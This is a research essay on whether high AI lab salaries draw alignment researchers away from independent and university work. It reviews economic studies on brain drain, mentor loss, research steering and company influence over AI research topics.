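A pay gap can have very little effect on a research agenda if labs make few offers, if many equally good people are waiting to replace those who leave, or if the work continues inside the labs.

Independent groups can also close the gap by raising salaries, but then they can afford fewer people. A group with $20 million a year for pay could employ 100 researchers at $200,000 or 50 at $400,000. Paying the higher salary to compete with labs would halve its staff even if nobody left for a lab, so a count of departures would not include this loss.

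### Steering and the loss of mentors

Sorting is over once a researcher accepts a job. Steering begins afterwards, when an employer or funder changes what the researcher works on.

An example of sorting is a theorist who studies agent foundations at a nonprofit and takes a lab job in safety training because it pays more. If the lab instead hires her to continue her theory and a manager moves her to a product team a year later, that is steering. High pay may have brought her to the lab, but the manager's decision changed her topic. Pay can then make it harder for her to object, since she would lose her salary and any unvested shares if she resigned.

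In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that scientists needed a substantial amount of funding to move even slightly away from their usual work. The extra cost may be worthwhile, he found, because more productive scientists pursued these grants.

A lab can also steer its staff by refusing computing power for one project and providing plenty for another, much as the company in Aghion and colleagues' model buys equipment for only one kind of work. The drawback is that people may resign or demand more pay to stay.

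Companies don't always use this power. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let certain employees spend one day a week on their own research. In an extension of their model, managers have to spend effort to find out which approach is best. When a project is far from making money, that effort isn't worth much, so managers often leave the scientists alone. As the payoff gets closer, managers take more control. An alignment researcher could therefore join a lab with freedom and lose it because the work had become commercially useful. A study covering only the first year after the move would miss any steering that came later.

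The loss of mentors takes even longer to show. Suppose the theorist keeps working on her topic at the lab but stops supervising students. Others can still read her papers, but fewer people learn how to continue her work.

A hypothetical agenda has 100 researchers, ten of whom are mentors. Each mentor brings in one new person a year, and 10 percent of researchers leave each year for ordinary reasons, so the agenda stays the same size. Then five mentors move to labs and nobody replaces them. That leaves 95 people, and the agenda now gains only five a year. It shrinks to about 77 people after five years and about 66 after ten. If nothing else changes, it eventually settles at 50.

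This result depends on the mentors being hard to replace. If five junior researchers could start supervising within a year, the agenda would soon recover. Labs can also train newcomers themselves, or let their staff advise students elsewhere. An agenda is most at risk in a young field, where few people have enough experience to take over.

The mechanisms need different remedies. Better salaries at independent groups would reduce sorting, and part-time supervision by lab staff would replace some lost mentors. Neither would stop a lab from moving its own employees to other topics, though good jobs elsewhere would make it easier for those employees to leave.

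### Does low pay select for commitment?

Some people in effective altruism think nonprofits should be wary of paying too much. Researchers make many choices that nobody can fully check, such as which result to follow up and when to abandon a project. Someone who cares about preventing harm from AI may choose differently from someone who wants an interesting, well-paid job. If only committed people will accept a modest salary, low pay helps an employer find them.

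*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* argues that better-funded causes attract more talent and encourage people to convince themselves that the well-paid career is also the most useful one. In alignment, a researcher could sincerely come to believe, perhaps partly because of a lab salary, that the agendas labs favour are the most important.

*Remuneration in effective altruism* is sceptical of using low pay to test people's values, and argues that effective altruists respond to money much like everyone else. Willingness to take a pay cut is also a poor sign of research judgement, because a generous person may still choose projects badly, while someone who chooses carefully may need the higher salary to support children.

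Field experiments on public-sector hiring give the screening argument only partial support. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues worked with Zambia's government as it recruited rural health workers. The recruitment posters stressed career advancement in some districts and serving the community in others. The career posters drew applicants who were more talented on average but cared less about helping others.

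The most talented applicants, however, cared just as much in both groups. Talented people have better alternatives, so those who still apply for a rural health job probably care about it a lot. The selection panels mostly hired the most talented applicants. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 percent. All the recruits got the same information about promotion once they joined, so the difference in performance probably came from who applied.

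In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) tested how pay affected recruitment in Mexico's public sector. Higher wages attracted applicants who had higher IQs and were no less motivated to do public work. They also made people more likely to accept the job, and a 10 percent rise in pay increased the supply of workers by roughly 20 percent (an elasticity of about 2). But Ashraf and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deserranno in which the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for a nonprofit job that combined sales and health work.

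The Zambian result depends on employers being able to recognise the best applicants. That is harder in alignment research, where experts disagree about which agendas are promising. An independent group that raised its pay might attract stronger candidates and still hire the wrong ones. It could best guard against this with a good selection process, such as a paid trial project on a question the candidate chose. Keeping pay low wouldn't solve the problem, because the group couldn't tell whether someone who accepted a low salary had good judgement or was only enthusiastic.

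Low pay also selects for private wealth, because a researcher with rich parents can turn down $300,000 a year more easily than an equally committed one with debts. Boar and Lashkari (2021), in *Occupational Choice and the Intergenerational Mobility of Welfare*, found from US survey data that children of higher-income families were more likely to choose occupations with autonomy, intellectual stimulation and respect. They argue that family money lets people put the quality of a job before its pay. In the sorting example, private wealth as well as love of the agenda would therefore affect who stayed.

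A commenter on *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods* argued that offering flexible hours or status instead of money attracts the people who value these things most, and that experienced candidates are more likely to want money. If so, an independent group that relies on low pay to find committed people will tend to lose the experienced people who could train the others.

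## What happened when AI researchers left universities for companies?

Companies have been hiring AI researchers away from universities for more than a decade, long enough for economists to study their later careers. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. So many others made similar moves that people began to call this an "AI brain drain". Few of these researchers worked on alignment, but their careers are the best large-scale evidence of how people respond to a widening pay gap and what they produce after they move.

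### Pay and departures from 2001 to 2021

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked published papers to US census records of jobs and earnings to trace the work histories of 42,000 AI researchers. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published most often in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision or data science. Many earlier studies tracked people through their papers, so they could not follow anyone who stopped publishing.

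| | Around 2001 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of AI researchers | 48% | 68% |
| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| Industry's share of AI patents | 86% | 95% |
| Top 1% pay, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% pay, universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% pay, industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10% pay, universities | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The pay figures are in 2015 dollars and show roughly what someone had to earn to be in the top 1 or 10 percent. At the top 1 percent mark, the gap between industry and universities grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. The true gap was probably wider, because the records include vested shares and exercised options but not unexercised options or later gains on shares.

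The figures for the top 10 percent are more relevant to an ordinary alignment researcher. The pay gap at that level grew from about $53,000 in 2001 to $332,000 by 2021, so the change extended beyond a few stars. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22 percent after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because PhD students and part-time teachers made up a larger share of the total.

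The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021, while among older researchers it reached only 1.1 percent. If the 2021 rate continued, about 29 percent of researchers under 40 would leave within five years. About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

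The number of university AI researchers in the data still roughly tripled, from 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020. The number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

The timing of the departures fits other explanations as well as it fits higher pay. Top industry pay began rising sharply in the early 2010s, just as a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and companies started building much larger computing systems. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rate at which young researchers left for large, long-established firms then rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent a year, while moves to other employers stayed flat. These firms could offer more money, but they also had the data and computing power that transformers needed, and the census data can't show which of these attracted people.

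### What changed after the move

To find out how a move affected researchers' output, Akcigit and colleagues compared those who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 with those who moved between universities in the same period. This is fairer than a comparison with people who stayed put, because people who change jobs may already differ from colleagues who don't. The study compared people of the same age in the same field and year. It excluded the year just before the move, when people may work less because they are looking for a job. It also kept only those who stayed in the same sector for four years before the move and four years after it, so the results describe lasting moves.

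| Outcome | Leavers' average before the move | Three years after, relative to university movers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.09 | About 65% lower |
| Chance of publishing in a given year | 65% | 30 points lower |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | About 530% higher |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 4% | 6 points higher |

The 530 percent rise in patents is small in absolute terms, from 0.06 a year per researcher to about 0.38, or roughly one patent every two and a half years. Applied to the leavers' earlier output, the 65 percent fall in papers means that each published about 1.35 fewer a year, a loss of about four papers for every patent gained. The patent estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a doubling to an eighteenfold rise. The fall in papers is estimated much more precisely, at between 57 and 71 percent.

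Earnings rose 63 percent more for AI researchers who went to industry than for those who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent. That is close to the premium Stern's biologists seemed to need to give up scientific freedom. Jobs with that freedom paid them 20 percent less, which means jobs without it paid 25 percent more. If AI researchers value freedom about as much as the biologists did, most of the 63 percent was more than they needed to make up for losing it, and so was a real incentive to leave.

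The study's averages imply that researchers who left for companies had earned around $57,000 a year, compared with about $90,000 for those who moved between universities. Many were probably PhD students or postdocs, and most were not highly paid professors. For those still in training, some of the pay rise would have come from finishing it.

The fall in publishing could be partly due to which researchers chose to move to companies, and partly due to their employers. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move, which makes the comparison more convincing, but some researchers may have moved because they had grown tired of writing papers. Roach and Sauermann's survey found that PhD students who preferred industry already cared less about recognition from other scientists.

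The effect may also be larger now. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, US technology firms let the academics they hired in the mid-2010s keep publishing, but began to reconsider how much they shared after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The census data stop in 2021, so they miss both this change and the recent surge in pay.

### Did their subjects change?

Akcigit and colleagues didn't examine whether people changed subject after they moved. The nearest evidence is in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), for which Miserocchi, Noray and Wu matched 150,000 computer scientists' conference papers to their online career profiles. They compared people who joined Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with people who took tenure-track university jobs (which can lead to a permanent post).

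Five years after the move, researchers who joined the big firms were publishing 57 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison group. Their AI papers fell by 46 percent and their papers in other areas of computer science by 65 percent. They became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper but less likely to write a highly cited paper on anything else. The move seems to have narrowed their published work towards a subject the companies could use.

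Within AI, the papers of researchers who left for companies fell least in language and most in computer vision and at general AI conferences. These categories are too broad to show whether someone kept the same research question. An interpretability researcher who switched to making a chatbot more helpful could appear in the same category before and after.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves result in about 1,050 fewer public AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers a year. They treat the numbers cautiously because people who hope to be hired by a big firm may publish unusually fast beforehand, which would make the later fall look too large. But people whose output was already growing quickly might have published even more had they stayed.

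The two studies differ on who leaves. In the census data, people who went to industry had published 2.09 papers a year, compared with 3.39 for those who changed universities. In the other study, people who joined the six big firms had published more than those who went on to tenure-track jobs. The findings differ partly because the comparison groups do, since people moving between universities include established professors. The employers also differ. The census study counts anything outside higher education as "industry", including hospitals, which attracted many of the older leavers, whereas the biggest technology firms can be more selective.

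### Who companies recruit

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that researchers with influential papers and those in deep learning left universities for companies more often than others. They had no salary data, so they couldn't separate money from other motives. An updated version, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions left at the highest rates.

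In a widely repeated estimate from the 2025 work, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The estimate comes from a statistical model and compares two very different groups, so it is a poor guide to the typical young researcher. In the census data, people under 40 left at about six times the rate of older people.

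Companies' interest in a researcher can depend partly on luck. Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores and rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Decisions on borderline papers can be close to arbitrary. When NeurIPS, another top conference, had papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60 percent of those the first had accepted. Comparing ICLR authors with similar scores and backgrounds is therefore fairly close to an experiment that randomly gives some people a publication.

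Authors whose first submission was accepted were 3 percentage points more likely than rejected authors to be at one of the six big firms a year later, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely over the following two years. Among students and postdocs, the difference reached 9.4 points after three years. Accepted and rejected authors presumably wanted high pay about equally, but higher pay can only move the people companies choose to hire, so the difference came mostly from employers' hiring decisions.

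When independent groups and universities help a junior researcher publish at a top conference, they advance their research agenda but also make that person more visible to companies. Publishing doesn't always lead to industry, though. After an acceptance, women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track job and saw no lasting rise in big-firm employment, while men showed the opposite pattern. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain part of this. If so, a determined university can sometimes outcompete companies for a promising researcher.

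Studies differ on whether movers' later work is better or worse. In the 2021 version of their work, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations rose after a move but that the gain faded. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that movers' research tended to become less novel and less influential, whereas Miserocchi and colleagues found that movers produced more highly cited AI papers. Citations are an uncertain guide to quality, because a paper on a popular method can collect thousands without being unusual, and an original paper on a neglected question may get very few.

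### What their students lost

When professors leave, they stop teaching, supervising and publishing. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied whether these departures affected how many AI start-ups their universities' students later founded. In a 2022 draft, they counted 211 AI professors who wholly or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups.

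The losses were concentrated among influential people. Early results described in *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) show that departing professors' papers received 4 percent of their university's AI citations in 2010 and 20 percent in 2018.

Gofman and Jin then studied 504 AI company founders who graduated between 2010 and 2018. When a university's loss of tenured AI professors was one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer of its later graduates founded AI companies. Those who did raised about 20 percent less early funding, or $1.66 million. The effect was strongest for master's and PhD students, at top-ten computer science departments, and when the departing professors worked on deep learning, the newest and most specialised part of the field.

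The timing suggests that the students missed out on knowledge. Departures four to six years before graduation, when most of the students had yet to enrol, had a clear effect, while those in the last three years had none, presumably because the professor had already taught the students.

Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. After the professors left, the universities attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships as before, which suggests that the best students had not gone elsewhere. A local slump that hurt both professors and start-ups is an unlikely explanation, because 87 percent of the founders set up in a different city from their university. There was also no sign that the universities produced fewer software companies of other kinds, as they should have if they were in general decline. These tests rule out the simplest alternatives, although they are not an experiment.

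Founding a company is very different from continuing a line of research, but both depend on specialist knowledge passing from one generation to the next. If alignment agendas lose successors after the same delay, the departure of mentors between 2023 and 2025 would have most of its effect between 2027 and 2031, and a count of alignment researchers taken today would not show it.

The damage from a departure depended on how hard the person was to replace, as in the earlier example of an agenda that lost five mentors. Gofman reports that universities saw no measurable fall in start-ups when they replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing. The fall was larger where the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked institution.

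Professors who kept a university post after joining a company seemed to do more harm than those who left completely. They had less time for students, and by keeping their posts they prevented the university from hiring a full-time successor. Gofman cautions that the most prominent professors are also the most likely to keep a university post, so their students may have had more to lose. Still, the finding suggests that relying on lab staff to supervise outside students part-time is risky, especially if it discourages a university from hiring someone new.

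### What companies contributed

Moving to a company can also make a researcher's work more useful to everyone. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) gives the example of Hinton, who joined Google and worked with colleagues there to develop distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had introduced the basic idea almost a decade earlier, but Google had the data and computing power to make it work with large neural networks, and it wanted models small enough to run on phones. The distillation paper was public, and other researchers have cited it more than 14,000 times.

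To test whether this was typical, Yue studied 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time. At leading conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for the rest. Most of that difference arose because companies hire stronger researchers. Among papers by the same person, company involvement was still associated with 12 to 44 percent more citations, after adjusting for field. The benefit was greatest for the most cited papers and for companies with more resources.

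At companies, the same researchers were also more likely to write papers on topics such as language processing and engineering, and less likely to apply AI to medicine, biochemistry or physics. Yue's explanation is that companies provide resources but also impose constraints. Researchers have to give something up for those resources unless they already want to study something the company finds useful.

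That describes much alignment work better than "brain drain" does. A researcher who wants to test oversight methods on the largest models may achieve far more inside a lab, and others can build on the results if the lab publishes them. Someone working on a theory of agency gains little from a lab's computing power and may face pressure to change subject. But everyone in Yue's sample kept a university post, so they may have had more freedom to choose topics and publish than someone who left completely.

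Gofman's findings suggest that a joint appointment could produce more influential papers and still leave the university's students worse off. Judging such an arrangement by citations alone would miss the harm to students.

### Proposals for keeping researchers in public science

The debate over remedies is partly about whether universities should try to match company pay. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in Nature that they shouldn't, in an essay also posted on Schneier on Security as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). They mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, and describe such offers as a bet on lone geniuses. They argue that science depends instead on teams and decades of shared work. They cite research showing that papers by larger teams tend to have more impact, and give the discovery of gravitational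 waves as an example of what a strong institution can do.

A reader who commented on the essay made the good objection that companies may pay stars highly for what they add to a team, as a football club does when it buys Cristiano Ronaldo. The reader had also found more cooperation in a company's research division than at an elite university, where research groups had little to do with one another.

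Schneier and Sanders propose that universities build AI as a public good, spread pay more evenly across ranks, and offer intellectual freedom and recognition for public service that companies can't match.

Their example of public-interest AI is Apertus, a language model built by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers have released the model, its training data and details of its development. It is meant to be trustworthy and useful to public administrations and businesses, and does not compete with the frontier labs' models. A project like this could remove one reason for alignment researchers to join a company, because they could study how training data shape a model's behaviour without a lab's permission. It would help less with questions about abilities that only the most advanced models have.

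Schneier and Sanders would raise PhD stipends and postdoc salaries while limiting the growth of star professors' pay. The evidence on who leaves supports only the raises, which would go to young researchers, who earn least and leave most often. Even doubling a US postdoc's salary to about $100,000 would leave it far below what AI labs pay, but it might be enough to keep someone who preferred university work and was leaving because of rent or debt.

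Holding down senior pay is riskier. Gofman and Jin found that students suffered most when universities lost tenured professors from top departments, the people such a limit would affect. Raising junior pay at the expense of those professors could keep some successors but lose the people who train them. Adequate replacements seemed to prevent the damage, so a university might do better to spend the money on two strong supervisors in each specialist area.

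The proposal to compete on freedom would work best for people who already value it, as many scientists plausibly do, but choosing freedom costs them more as the pay gap grows. In 2001, the gap at the top 10 percent mark was about $53,000, so a researcher willing to give up $50,000 a year for independence would have nearly covered it. By 2021, the same $50,000 covered less than a sixth of the gap.

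### How far the evidence applies to alignment

Many alignment researchers choose jobs partly because they want to reduce the risks from AI, which could make them harder to recruit with money. A German survey offers some support for this. In *Matching or Clashing*, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) asked 469 scientists in various fields whether they wanted to leave academia for the private sector and whether a company had offered them a job, then checked where they were working more than three years later.

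Wanting to leave was the best predictor of leaving, and a job offer made scientists who already wanted to go more likely to do so. Those who had an offer but didn't want to leave were the least likely to move, even less likely than those with neither an offer nor a wish to go. They may have had unusually good academic prospects, since companies tend to approach successful people. Even so, the result suggests that an attractive offer often doesn't change the mind of someone committed to their present work.

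Researchers committed to a mission may still join the labs. A researcher who thinks AI will be safest if careful people work at the leading companies already wants to join one, and high pay makes that decision easier. Another who thinks outsiders must hold companies to account has a reason to refuse. Pay probably has the most influence on researchers who are unsure where they would do more good, and a field that disagrees about strategy could have many of them.

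Alignment may be more exposed to these departures than other fields because it is young. A large share of its researchers are at the career stage when people most often leave universities, and few have tenure to give up.

Some of the measures also suit alignment research poorly. In the census study, a professor who left to join METR would count as having gone to industry, even though the move would strengthen independent alignment research. Patents are a poor measure of progress on AI safety. Alignment researchers also often publish on blogs and forums, which conference databases don't cover, so a fall in formal papers could overstate how much of their work had disappeared from public view.

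Akcigit and colleagues argue in their conclusion that universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which may get less attention where commercial incentives dominate. They didn't test this, because they compared how many papers and patents researchers produced before and after a move, not what the work was about.

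## Does company money change what AI research is about?

Several studies compare the content of company and university papers across AI as a whole. They cover company employees, academics who write papers with them and academics who take company grants, so their results reflect more than the effect of high salaries. Most find that company research covers a somewhat narrower range of topics, but none can show that company money caused the difference.

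### How much AI research involves companies

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in Science, that 22 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had company co-authors in 2000 and 38 percent did in 2020. By 2021, companies also produced 96 percent of the largest AI models. Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

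Companies built over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to United Nations University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

The share of AI conference papers with a company author has fallen. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and found that this share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the peak for joint company and university papers to 2020 or 2021. The trend varies by field. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the rate of collaboration with companies fell to 11 percent in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 but rose quickly in computer vision.

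Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, show no such decline. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) classified AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by where their authors worked. Their adjusted counts imply that about 36 percent had a company author in 2021, and about the same share did in 2025. The number of these papers nearly quadrupled, from about 4,500 to 16,300, but university output grew almost as fast. The 2025 share could be off by about five percentage points either way, because Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't identify the authors' employers for more than a third of that year's papers and filled the gap by checking a sample of 50.

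Companies may therefore be skipping conferences more often without publishing less. Meta and OpenAI, for example, released their reports on the LLaMA and GPT-4 models without going through a conference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing details such as dataset sizes and training code for several of their most expensive systems, according to United Nations University. Any comparison of published papers covers only what companies choose to release, which may be quite different from what their researchers work on.

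### Do companies study a narrower range of topics?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) made the most direct test in *A narrowing of AI research?* They collected AI preprints posted up to August 2020 and sorted the abstracts into several hundred topics, using software that groups words that tend to appear together. They then measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two.

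Universities publish far more papers than companies, which could make their research look more varied. To allow for this, Klinger and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

The evidence was weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, companies usually had a narrower research focus than other institutions that published the same amount. But in 13 of the 18 versions of this analysis, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and in three of those 13, companies had a broader focus. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain.

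Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, recommendation systems, online advertising and the hardware that runs large models. University researchers wrote relatively more about medicine, the law and ethics of AI, and methods other than deep learning. Companies also did relatively more work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, so commercial interest doesn't always draw research away from safety problems.

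The finding on ethics may depend on how one counts. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Hagendorff and Meding found no significant difference in how often company and university papers used terms related to social impact. They also found that university papers took up fashionable topics about two years later than company papers. This lag could mean that companies set the agenda, or only that they have the equipment to work on new methods first.

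Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, examined about 9,250 papers with public code in four areas of AI to see whether academics were starting to work like company researchers. In each area, university papers covered a wider range of topics than papers with a company author, and they combined topics in less conventional ways. Teams that mixed company and university researchers chose topics much as company teams did, but university teams working alone did not, so companies had not drawn the whole field towards their interests.

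Maganur and Kejriwal also found only a third to a half as many papers by mixed teams as there would be if people chose their co-authors at random, even after adjusting for missing information. That limits how far companies can spread their interests through joint work.

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers that were theoretical also fell, from 15 percent in 2015 to 6 percent in 2024. Companies' presence at conferences doesn't explain this decline well, because it continued after 2021, when companies' share of papers was falling too. The number of theoretical papers still rose, from roughly 120 in 2014 to 720 in 2024, because the conferences grew tenfold.

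### Novelty and the effect of grants

A narrow range of topics could still contain many original ideas. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, measured the originality of AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020. A paper scored as novel if it cited publications that other authors rarely cite together.

University teams scored higher on novelty than company teams, even after adjustment for field, team size and the authors' seniority. Company teams' papers attracted more attention, and those from 2015 were 74 percent more likely to be among the most-cited tenth. In mixed teams, papers whose first and last authors came from universities tended to be more novel and to attract fewer citations, while papers led by company researchers showed the opposite pattern.

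The measure gives high scores to unusual combinations, whether or not they are good ideas. One paper that scored as highly novel applied a type of neural network to chest X-rays. A paper that solved a central problem in machine learning while citing only the standard machine learning literature would score poorly. Academics write more about medicine, so part of their lead may come from applying familiar methods to new subjects.

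*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gets closer to the effect of money than the work of Liang and colleagues, because it compares funders instead of employers. It draws on the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that named a big technology company rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The true figures are probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder.

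| | Big Tech funding | Public or nonprofit funding | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations received | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Share of references to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Average age of the work cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

The differences in content are small compared with the large gap in citations. Papers with Big Tech funding drew on a slightly narrower set of fields, and the work they cited was about three months newer than the work cited in papers with no named funder.

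Gnewuch and Ruas also describe Big Tech-funded research as more insular, but their figures give little support for that. Papers with Big Tech funding cited one another 2 percent more than the average for all kinds of paper, and the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite papers of their own kind.

Another of their comparisons exaggerates the companies' lead. They report that 12 percent of Big Tech-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of those with public or nonprofit funding. But a Big Tech-funded paper needed only 570 citations to count, while one with public or nonprofit funding needed 893. Comparing medians is fairer, and the companies still lead by about two to one.

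### Did the money change the topics?

A company that wants a better language model will look to hire and fund people who already work on language, and their papers will differ from other academics' papers even if the company never influences their decisions. Economists call this selection. A funding effect, by contrast, is a difference in topics or findings that arises because an interested party paid for the research.

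Comparing company-funded academics with others only after the grants can overstate the effect of the money, because the two groups may already have worked on different topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of papers on topics a company could use rose from 50 to 60 percent among funded academics, and from 25 to 30 percent among academics without grants. The gap is now 30 points, but 25 of those existed before the grants, so only five could be their effect.

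None of the studies above makes this before-and-after comparison. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for researchers who move between universities and companies. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest following researchers who make that move to see whether their research topics change.

Even a before-and-after comparison could mislead, because people who apply for company grants may already be planning to change topic. A lottery would solve this problem. If a company had 100 good applications and money for 50, it could pick the winners at random, and researchers could then compare what the two groups went on to study. Without a lottery, they could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose conference papers were borderline. For jobs, they could compare candidates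 who just passed a lab's final round of interviews with those who just failed. Any of these comparisons would need finer categories than "language" or "computer vision" to detect a change of research question.

Awarding grants by lottery would still not show whether people had changed topic in order to apply. Winners and losers would both have rewritten their plans before the draw, so the two groups would look alike even if the company had shifted both. To detect that shift, researchers would need to compare the field with a similar one where no company grants were on offer, tracking both from before the company announced its programme.

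Many academics may face this kind of pressure. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that 59 percent of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. These ties alone don't show that anyone changed topics or softened a conclusion.

#### The cost of computing power

University researchers may also avoid certain topics because they can't afford to study them. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable AI models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Of the models that used the most computing power for their time, university labs built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

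Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10 percent rise in how often abstracts mentioned computing power was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percent in the share of papers by university teams. The fall was steeper in language research.

This pattern could appear even if no company hired an academic or attached conditions to a grant. If cost is the main obstacle, giving universities more computing power would do more to broaden their research than matching company salaries.

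### Choosing a topic and biasing a result

The best-known evidence on company funding comes from medicine. Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, have found that industry-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. Both kinds of trial test whether a drug works, so this consistent difference suggests that sponsors may influence how researchers design, analyse or report trials. The difference could also arise because companies are good at choosing drugs that will succeed, so selection is a problem in medicine too.

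A company can influence which topics researchers study without biasing their results. If it pays for research on recommendation systems and none on medical imaging, its findings may be accurate, and checking its papers won't reveal what went unstudied. Other scientists can expose a biased result by repeating the experiment, but studying a neglected topic takes new people and money.

The comparisons of AI papers cover topics, novelty and citations, but they don't test whether companies and universities reach different answers to the same question. In alignment, bias is most likely to matter when a lab evaluates its own product, rather than when it chooses a topic, such as by funding interpretability and ignoring agent foundations. A lab reporting that its new training method makes a model more honest has a stake in the result, as a drug manufacturer does when it tests its own drug.

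Companies can also distort the record by withholding work. Klinger and colleagues mention that Google opposed a paper, co-written by its own staff, on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research on AI ethics, left the company after the dispute. If a company blocks unwelcome papers, its published research will give too favourable a picture even if every paper is accurate.

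Thompson, who co-wrote the Science article, told Eastwood in an interview that research on advanced AI is also harder to divide between universities and companies than drug research is. Universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost, and companies can then pay for the expensive trials. But adding something new to a system like ChatGPT means building on the entire model. Aghion and colleagues' model, in which universities work on early ideas and companies handle later development, therefore fits drugs better than it fits some kinds of alignment research.

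### What other researchers gain

Company research can be narrow and still very useful to everyone else. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers with a company author averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. Companies' focus on popular topics explains only a little of the gap, because papers with company authors still received about twice as many citations as other papers with similar topics and publication dates.

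The companies' advantage is less clear in other samples. Houssard found that papers by university teams attracted more citations than those by company teams, and that papers by mixed teams attracted the most. Färber and Tampakis mention a study by Hartmann and Henkel of 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016, in which company and university research was of similar quality. The companies' advantage may therefore be fairly recent, or may depend on how a study treats joint papers.

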